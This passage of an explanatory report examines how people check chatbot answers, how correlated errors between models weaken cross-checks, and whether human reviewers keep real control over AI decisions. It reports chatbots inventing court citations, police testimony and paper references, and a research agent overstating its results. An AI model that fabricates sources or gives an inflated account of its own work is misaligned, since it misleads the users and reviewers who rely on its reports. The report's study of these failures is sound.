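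The cards lowered trust by a moderate amount (0.45 of a standard deviation), and the health cards lowered it further. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, except that participants who knew more about AI felt more confident with the cards than with the one-line warning. The researchers measured that knowledge with only two questions.

This experiment measured only attitudes, since nobody had to decide whether a particular answer was right. Lower trust can help or hurt. In Yazan and colleagues' data, people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. A warning that makes people doubt every answer equally would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, and it would not help the woman tell which answers to doubt.

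### When people take medical questions to a chatbot

All of these experiments gave people a finished question. In life, people have to describe their problem themselves, and the best evidence on how well that works comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is a randomized study with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to work out what condition might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from waiting at home to seeking urgent care. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to use one of three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group could use any source they liked.

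Language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. When Bean and colleagues gave three models medical scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in the great majority of cases, but they were much less reliable about what to do next. People who used the same models named a relevant condition far less often than the models had alone, and they did no better than the control group at either naming a condition or deciding what to do next. Bean and colleagues conclude in their summary that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

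To see where the exchange failed, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. According to the journal's press release, carried by Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. This sample shows that both kinds of failure happen, but it is too small to show how much of the gap each accounts for. Even if a chatbot lists the correct condition among several possibilities, the person with the symptoms still has to pick it out, which takes some of the knowledge they wanted from the chatbot.

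An incomplete question can produce an answer with no visible fault. Because the woman did not name her blood pressure tablets, a chatbot could reply with a statement that is true of most such tablets and supported by a good source, but wrong about hers. Checking the statement against its source would not reveal the problem.

The three models date from 2024, and providers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, in which case people would do better with them than the participants did. Higher exam scores would not show that people do better, since the older models already scored close to the maximum. The researchers found that neither standard tests nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would fare. Finding out would require repeating the study with current models and real people.

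### Deciding when to check

Nobody can check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which 88% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking. A user therefore needs some way of choosing, and a simple rule from decision theory covers most cases. Check an answer when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check would catch the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the loss that the check can be expected to prevent.

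Suppose the woman thinks there is a 5% chance that the chatbot is wrong about the ibuprofen. If it is wrong, the leaflet in the medicine box would reveal the mistake 80% of the time. She would pay £2,000 to avoid the harm that a wrong answer might do her, and she values the five minutes of reading at £1. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £2,000 = £80, so she should read the leaflet. If she had asked how long to boil an egg, and a bad egg would cost her 50p, a check with the same probabilities would be worth 2p, which is less than the £1 value of her time, so she should skip it.

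The numbers are guesses, but the decision often does not depend much on them. With the other figures fixed, reading the leaflet is worthwhile as long as the chance of error is above 1 in 1,600. No published test could show that a chatbot is that reliable on her question. This is why the first thing to ask is how serious an error would be. That varies more between questions than the other quantities do, and she knows more about it than anyone at the provider does.

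In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 11% of participants said they adjusted their trust to the situation, for example by relying on a chatbot for everyday purchases but not for important questions in areas they knew nothing about. The real share may be higher, because the questions were open and others may do the same without having mentioned it.

People tend to overlook d, the chance that a check will catch a mistake. Rereading the answer takes almost no effort, but it will almost never catch a wrong date. A check also leaves some risk. If the leaflet matches the chatbot's answer, the chance of error falls from 5% to about 1%, because checking the leaflet would miss one mistake in five. If a call to the pharmacist would also catch 80% of the remaining mistakes, it is still worth about £17 at the same stakes. Each further check is worth less, so at some point she should stop.

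Checking can also do harm. Yazan and colleagues describe five experiments in which people who searched the Web to evaluate false or misleading news articles became 18 to 22% more likely to believe them. Someone who checks a correct answer against a bad website may likewise end up rejecting it. The expected harm from such false alarms should be added to c on the right-hand side of the rule.

### What to check, and in what order

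When the stakes justify a check, it makes sense to start with the question. The medical study suggests adding the details a professional would ask for, or asking the chatbot what other information it needs. The user can then open the cited source, look for an independent one, rephrase the question and ask again, and consult a second system, roughly in that order, stopping when another step is no longer worth the effort.

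A user can open the cited source, find the sentence meant to support the claim, and check that it matches the claim and covers the same case. If the chatbot says ibuprofen is safe with "blood pressure medication" but the page discusses only one class of drug, the citation does not settle the user's question. If the page is missing or never mentions the claim, the user has good reason to distrust the answer, though the claim may still be true.

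A user can check an answer against an independent source, meaning one that would probably be right even when the chatbot is wrong. In their experiment, Yazan and colleagues used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer to each question. Participants who searched were therefore likely to find the same mistake, which may explain why visiting ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy. For a medicine, the leaflet or the regulator's page is a better check than the top five search results, which may all have copied from one another.

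**A user can ask the question again in other words.** Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which models changed their answers when someone challenged them, slightly rephrased the question or repeated it. If the answer changes, at least one version is wrong. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays in three attempts. A stable answer is weaker evidence, because a model can consistently repeat a mistake it learned in training. It is better to start a new conversation and word the question neutrally than to ask "are you sure?", since models sometimes abandon correct answers under pressure and may tell users what they want to hear. A later section describes this tendency.

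Questioning the chatbot further in the same conversation seems to offer little protection against its errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies and recorded how 77 people used it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Among those who let many errors into their final work, some hesitated over a reply and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but still accepted the false information. They also tended to skip the task instructions at the start and to copy whole sections at once. People who let few errors through read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted.

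These are correlations among young participants whom the researchers had told to use the chatbot. Careful people may be more likely both to read instructions and to notice mistakes. Still, working out what a good answer must contain before seeing one plausibly makes it easier to notice that something is missing. Professionals who review AI output face the same difficulty (see the next section).

### How much a second system adds

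Agreement between two chatbots feels like strong evidence. How strong it is depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

If two systems are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Even if they gave the same wrong answer every time both were wrong, an answer they agreed on would be wrong in only 0.01/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2%, of cases, compared with 10% for an answer from one system alone.

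Suppose two AI systems are each wrong in 10% of cases, and that when one is wrong, the other gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise. They share a wrong answer in 6% of cases, exactly one is wrong in 8%, and both are right in 86%. When they agree, their answer is wrong in 0.06/(0.86 + 0.06), or about 6.5%, of cases. Agreement therefore lowers the user's risk from 10% to about 6.5%, but the user probably feels much safer than that.

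*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

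This 60% covers only cases in which both models are wrong, unlike the 60% in the example. The user also needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. The table shows the effect of that rate for two systems that are each wrong 10% of the time and that, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| When the first system is wrong, the second is also wrong | An agreed answer is wrong |
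|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.7% |
| 50% of the time | 3.4% |
| Always | 6.3% |

The top row assumes that one system's errors are unrelated to the other's. That is unlikely for real models, because some questions are hard for all of them, so the true figure is probably in a lower row. The figures also come from multiple-choice tests. Free-text answers can be wrong in far more ways, so two models guessing a birthday will rarely give the same date. They will agree on a wrong answer mostly when the same thing misleads both, such as a popular misconception or a faulty web page.

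Choosing a system from another company helps a little. On the larger leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same underlying architecture. But some pairs from different companies almost always gave the same wrong answer. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies. The models in the study are from 2025 or earlier. If that pattern has continued, today's leading systems make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

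A user can learn more by asking a second chatbot the original question, without showing it the first chatbot's answer, and comparing the two answers herself. Showing it the first answer and asking whether it is correct does not help much. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, because it counted wrong answers as correct when they matched the marker's own. It also counted correct answers as wrong when the marker's own answer was wrong.

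Yazan and colleagues' experiment also found a clear benefit from consulting another AI source only when the chatbot had been right. When it had been wrong, people who consulted another AI source were not significantly more accurate. The second source mostly reassured people about correct answers, which is useful against underreliance.

Shared errors lower d in the rule. A second system with independent errors would catch at least nine in ten of the first one's mistakes, but the second system in the 60% example catches only four in ten. Asking a second system is still worthwhile because it takes so little effort, and disagreement is a clear signal to look further. When the stakes are high, though, agreement is a poor reason to stop checking. If the first chatbot's answer to the woman has a 5% chance of being wrong and a second chatbot with this many shared errors agrees with it, the chance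 of error is still about 3%, and reading the leaflet is still worth £50 to her.

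## Does a human who makes the final decision keep control?

Organisations that use AI for serious decisions usually promise that a person will make the final one. A doctor confirms the diagnosis, a caseworker approves the benefit claim, and a lawyer signs the court filing. Similarly, only the woman with the blood pressure tablets decides whether to take the ibuprofen. Human oversight is an arrangement in which a person can understand, check, overrule or stop an AI system. The promise of oversight assumes that this person controls the outcome and that their review improves it. Either assumption can be false even when the person makes the final decision.

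### What control requires

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, an influential philosophical account of control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) took up the debate over how people could stay in control of a weapon that selects its own targets. They meant their answer to cover other automated decisions too. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on helps cause the result, but has too little information and too few options to change it for a good reason.

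Their first condition, **tracking**, is that the system, including the people who operate the machine, must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. They take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it if it were false. Suppose a viewer leaves a Wimbledon final to make coffee. While she is away, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, which Roger Federer won. She comes back, sees him win and believes he has won this year's final. He does go on to win it, so her belief is true, but she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. An image classifier can be right by luck in a similar way. One program distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

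One way to test whether a reviewer has control over a decision is to ask whether they would still have approved the AI's recommendation if it had been wrong. If a caseworker would have, her approval gives her no real control over that decision.

The second condition, **tracing**, requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do and knows that others may hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for it because he chose to drink. A pilot who cannot override a collision-avoidance system in time may be responsible for not having checked it before the flight, or the responsibility may lie with the engineers and inspectors he relied on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that users have a duty to check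 in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible.

Control requires both conditions, but meeting them does not guarantee a good result, since people can fully control a system and use it for bad ends. The account does not specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, because that depends on the system's purpose. Experiments can test whether a particular reviewer meets the first condition.

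### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and notice when it malfunctions;
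- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, in place of one's own checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule applies to systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

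High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI for listed uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the work of judges. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

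Article 14 will not cover most everyday reliance on AI. The woman's general-purpose chatbot is normally outside the high-risk category. So is a chatbot that a lawyer uses to draft a brief, because the category's entry on courts concerns tools for judges.

The list in Article 14 mostly describes what overseers must be able to do. A reviewer could have all these abilities and still approve every recommendation, and knowing about automation bias does not make a person immune to it. The article also mentions only the tendency to accept too much of the AI's output. Reviewers who reject correct output also do harm, and that harm grows as the AI improves.

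### When review makes results worse

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A human reviewer corrects 40% of the errors, which leaves 60. She also overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 45 errors. The total is then 105 errors, slightly more than the 100 without review.

In general, let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that she overturns. Then

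error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

Review improves the results only when e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f, or equivalently when

c/f > (1 − e)/e.

If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer must therefore be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one to improve the results. The reviewer in the example is only eight times as likely, so she introduces more errors than she corrects. The table shows how her review would change the results of more and less accurate systems.

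| AI's error rate | c/f must exceed | Error rate after her review |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 21.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 10.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 7.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 5.6% |

The reviewer removes more than a quarter of the worst system's errors, but she multiplies the best system's errors by more than five. A reviewer who was useful with an organisation's first AI system can therefore become harmful after an upgrade, even if she works the same way.

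Equivalently, review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's corrections are right. In the example, 40 of her 85 corrections were right, or 47%. This form of the condition is easier to check in practice, because an organisation can estimate the share by re-examining a sample of the decisions its reviewers overturned, without knowing the AI's error rate.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but often they are not. If a missed tumour is twenty times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, a reviewer who catches a few missed tumours may be worth having even if she adds more errors than she removes. Multiplying each side of e × c > (1 − e) × f by the harm of the errors concerned accounts for this difference. If the reviewer's objection triggers a second look rather than a reversal, a mistaken objection only wastes time.

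Experiments suggest that reviewers often fail to improve on the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, while results were more promising in tasks where they created something. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, but if the pattern has held, stronger systems make it more likely that a person with the final say will lower accuracy.

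*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to put into the formula. It reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on skin cancer, colonoscopy images, faked videos, online reviews, news headlines and the risk of rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. In about 21% of all cases, the AI was right and the person's own answer was wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of those cases. In about 13% of all cases, the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those cases.

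By these figures, people corrected about 45% of the AI's errors and replaced about 18% of its right answers with wrong ones. The first rate is 2.5 times the second, but at this AI error rate it would have to be more than 3.3 times as high for human review to reduce errors. The final error rate was roughly 26%, compared with 23% for the AI alone. This is a rough estimate from averages over very different tasks, but it shows that the example with 1,000 cases is plausible. Most of the damage came from people rejecting good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

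### Cognitive surrender

People who have not yet settled on an answer may err in the other direction. In a preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants had a chatbot next to the puzzle that they could use or ignore. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

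In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71% when it was set to give the right answer and 32% when it was set to give a wrong one. They consulted it about half the time, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

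Shaw and Nave use the term **cognitive surrender** for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone deliberately hands a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and continues to think about the result.

"Cognitive surrender" describes a state of mind, but the experiments mostly measured answers, so a participant who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing counts as having surrendered. People also often reach these wrong answers without help, so some of the 80% would have made the same mistake anyway. The fall from 46% to 32% is therefore a safer measure of the harm, although it includes puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot. Shaw said in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* that controlled puzzles do not fully show how people use AI, and that following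 AI's advice can improve judgement in many settings.

Motivation helped in another experiment, where some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and 8% of its right answers, compared with 12%. By the formula, the control group would improve an AI's accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 38% of the time, and the motivated group only if it were wrong more than about 16% of the time. This assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one, and that people would behave the same way with a more reliable chatbot. Few workplaces could copy the treatment in full, because reviewers rarely learn within seconds whether they were right.

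Whether people form their own answer before seeing the AI's may explain why Berger and colleagues found too little reliance and Shaw and Nave found too much. When people in the ten datasets disagreed with the AI, they already had an answer of their own to defend, whereas the puzzle solvers could ask the chatbot before thinking about the question. Reviewers at work usually see the AI's output first, so they may behave more like the puzzle solvers.

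### More output than people can review

Even a good reviewer needs time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 software developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect.

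The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and almost all the additional reviews were approvals without comment. Multiplying the shares by the volume suggests that the total number of pull requests with human comments rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The share with comments therefore seems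 to have fallen because the AI's output exceeded people's limited capacity for careful review, not because they became lazier.

Someone who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully or may never have opened the file. The records look the same either way, so they cannot show how often approval followed a careful reading. Both approvals would have satisfied a rule that a person must approve every change.

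It is less clear that the code got worse. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the lost comments had never prevented serious errors. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss security incidents, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain, and can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller increases in output and less pressure on reviewers.

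### Lawyers and invented citations

Court filings test human oversight under favourable conditions. A lawyer who signs a brief is personally responsible for it, has the training to judge it, and can look up any case it cites. California's rules are typical. Lawyers there may draft with AI but must verify everything they file, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attorneys used AI to write court filings, cited fake legal decisions* (2026).

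Many have not done so. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about material that AI invented, usually citations to cases that do not exist. According to the legal technology vendor Vaquill, the list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. A copy of the page from the spring listed 1,352. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The list therefore misses fabrications that nobody noticed. It also cannot show what share of AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Some of the growth may come from courts looking harder.

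One of these cases shows how the safeguard fails. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana found that seven quotations in a lawyer's brief were missing from the rulings it cited or misrepresented them. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the lawyer had written the brief with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. He said a law clerk had caught other invented quotations in the first draft. He asked Claude to correct them, believed the result was accurate, and filed it without reading it through. The judge fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

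This case meets the tracing condition, at least formally, since everyone knew who was responsible. It fails the tracking condition because the lawyer would have filed the same brief whether or not the quotations were real. Although he could have changed every word and a colleague had warned him, the chatbot's output in effect determined what the court would read.

In another case, a federal judge in New York fined a lawyer $2,500 for briefs with invented citations. She had told the court that she manually cross-checks citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the judge wrote that a manual check of any of them would have exposed the problem instantly. Looking up a citation catches nearly every invented one (c is close to 100%) and almost never rejects a real one (f is close to zero), so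 by the formula the check is worth making even if the AI is wrong only one time in a hundred.

These lawyers could have found out that the AI was wrong, but they did not check. The doctors in Berger and colleagues' data did look at the images and often still could not tell whether the AI was right. Better training in spotting melanomas might help a doctor, whereas a lawyer mainly needs a routine that makes it hard to file a brief before someone has opened every case it cites. Citations to real cases that do not support the argument are harder to catch, because someone has to read the decision.

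The person who suffers most from an error may not be the person who skipped the check. On 9 September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 for a brief containing police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had invented. The brief was for the murder appeal of a client serving a life sentence. According to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, the lawyer had given the chatbot a transcript and other case materials and presumed it would produce "a bulletproof summary".

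### Who takes the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He reports evidence that people cannot do what the policies require, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial systems, because human oversight looks like a safeguard. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision, although they chose the system and set the official's workload.

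A case in Delaware shows how a reviewer can end up responsible for work he had little chance to check. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited authorities AI had invented. The local counsel said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge fined only the other two. That seems sensible, but it depended on the judge asking how the work had reached the local counsel. An organisation that only looks up who approved a decision would have treated all three alike.

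Providers can similarly shift responsibility to users. The preprint *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026) argues that the standard warning that a chatbot may make mistakes leaves users formally responsible while they go on relying on the answers as before. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits the finding in the previous section that such warnings do little to help people decide which answers to doubt.

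Green's criticism is strongest where a reviewer has no time to check the output or cannot tell whether it is right. It is weaker for the Louisiana lawyer, who could have found the errors with a simple search. Blaming him seems fair, and the threat of a fine may make other lawyers more careful. But holding a caseworker responsible when she has two minutes per file and cannot see the evidence behind a risk score would do little to prevent the next error.

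Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. He does not propose removing people from decisions. Article 14 requires a design that lets reviewers intervene, and Green's proposal would also require evidence of how they actually perform, such as the share of their corrections that turn out to be right.

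### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A more hopeful reply to Green is that oversight may fail because of the order in which people and AI do the work. Berger and colleagues tested an alternative they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

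In the confirmation tree, people only have to judge the case, whereas a reviewer who sees the AI's advice has to judge whether that advice is right, which people do poorly.

Under this method, the AI's answer stands unless both people disagree with it. If each person is right with probability h, and everyone's errors are independent, they correct a share h² of the AI's errors and overturn a share (1 − h)² of its right answers. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and each person 80%. Then they correct 64% of its errors and overturn 4% of its right answers. The ratio is 16, well above the nine required by the formula for reviewers, and the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 7.2%. The second person has to look only at the 26% of cases where the first disagrees with the AI. With an AI this accurate, people who are right less than 75% of the time would still make the results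 worse.

In all ten datasets, the method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and about 4.5 points overall. The least accurate people gained most, about 8 points, compared with about 2 for the most accurate. When the AI also explained its advice, the method still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all from a study in which people were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews without help.

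However, the method is worse at correcting the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the confirmation tree was about 12 points less accurate than people who had seen its advice. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was usually right, and independent tiebreakers backed its correct answers 71% of the time, whereas people who saw correct advice that contradicted their own answer accepted it only 34% of the time. Tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers just 47% of the time, no better than chance. The cases that mislead an AI evidently tend to mislead people too, so their errors are not independent, although the formula assumes they are. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper on the method, likewise found that the method's success appears to depend on people and AI making uncorrelated decisions.

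By the same rough calculation as before, the confirmation tree was right about 77% of the time, about as often as the AI alone. On average, independent judgement seems to have stopped reviewers from making decisions less accurate, but it added little accuracy. It may still be useful if the law or the public requires human involvement, or if the AI could suddenly get worse, because a jump in disagreements would be an early sign of trouble.

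Another reason for caution is that Berger and colleagues simulated the method by recombining existing judgements, so their data don't show how tiebreakers behave when they know that a colleague and an AI disagree. A second person had to step in for 22% to 49% of cases, which costs money, although a hospital could reserve its most experienced doctors for those cases. Responsibility for the result can also be unclear, because the AI and the tiebreaker can together outvote the person who first examined the patient. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches does not go as far as this method, since the two people verify separately but both start from a match that the machine has proposed.

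All ten datasets also involve a choice between two options. Two legal briefs are harder to compare, but a lawyer can note which precedents he expects to find before he reads the AI's draft, and a caseworker can reach a provisional decision on a file before she opens the recommendation. This only works if they can still do the job without the AI, an ability that may fade with disuse, as a later section discusses. The woman with the tablets asked the chatbot because she had no answer of her own, so she cannot do this.

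## How can research done by AI be checked?

Checking research done by AI takes more work than checking an everyday answer, and is less likely to catch an error. Someone who asks a chatbot about blood pressure tablets can compare its answer with the leaflet, because pharmacologists have already settled the question. When an AI system produces a new theorem or finds a pattern in data, there is often no known answer to compare it with, and the person who asked for the work may be unable to follow it.

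The difficulty of checking depends on the task. Someone who uses AI to find and summarise earlier papers can read those papers. Someone who uses it to analyse data can rerun the analysis, though this won't show that it was the right analysis. For a new result, such as a proof, an expert may have to work through the whole argument.

### References to papers that do not exist

Invented references are the easiest of these errors to count, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, most of them preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. They used software to look up each title in large publication databases, then in Google Scholar. Some titles failed to match even before chatbots existed, for reasons such as garbled formatting, so the researchers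 counted only the rise above that earlier rate.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in a sample of biomedical journal articles, 0.39% on arXiv (an archive used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists) and 1.91% on SSRN (which hosts working papers in social science and law). The researchers estimate about 147,000 invented references in four collections in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year.

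Most affected papers mix a few invented references with many real ones, so spot checks often miss them. If 2 of a paper's 50 references are invented, a reader who looks up three at random has a 12% chance of finding an invented one.

In a letter in The Lancet, Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported a much lower rate after searching nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for fabricated references. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 had at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' biomedical sample have about 51 references each, so their 0.27% amounts to about 14 invented references per 100 papers, while the Lancet audit implies fewer than one. Topaz's team counted only references it had classified as fabrications, whereas Zhao's team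 estimated a total without classifying individual references, so its figure may include references to real papers with badly garbled titles. The true rate is uncertain by a factor of more than ten, but both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024.

Researchers who study language models have also published papers with invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 such papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025.

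None of these counts includes a real paper cited for something it doesn't show, because matching titles can't detect that.

Journals and archives have caught only some of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically audit reference lists. When journals later published biology preprints with invented references, 85% of these references remained in the published versions. Some publishers retract papers after someone complains. Taylor & Francis withdrew an editorial that three editors of an education journal had written for their journal. At least nine of its 31 references cited non-existent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. But publishers had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the papers that the Lancet audit flagged, and none because of the fake references, according to R&D World.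 The flagged papers included 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines.

Checking references before publication seems to take little work by comparison. Zhao's team used the databases and some automatic cleaning to match all but about 1.5% of references. That leaves an average of less than one unmatched reference in a paper with 50, which an editor could look up by hand.

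AI can also find papers that experts have missed. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had overlooked, and the company mistook them for new ones.

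### Experiments that run but prove little

In research that uses data and experiments, the conclusion can be wrong even when the references are real and the code works. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a way to test for this when no answer has been published. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and computers for experiments. Each paper's original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

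The agents did the engineering with almost no help. They repaired broken computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as medical records. The agent had to use signals from inside the model to design an alarm that goes off when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the predictions worse. It tried a few signals, which failed, and concluded that no internal signal would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent then recommended another alarm, which didn't use the model's internals. Nguyen recognised it as either one published method or part of another. He could not tell which, because the main text and the appendix described different tests.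 The agent reported that its alarm beat two established methods, but it had written its own version of one of them even though the original code was public. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data, where guessing would score 0.5.

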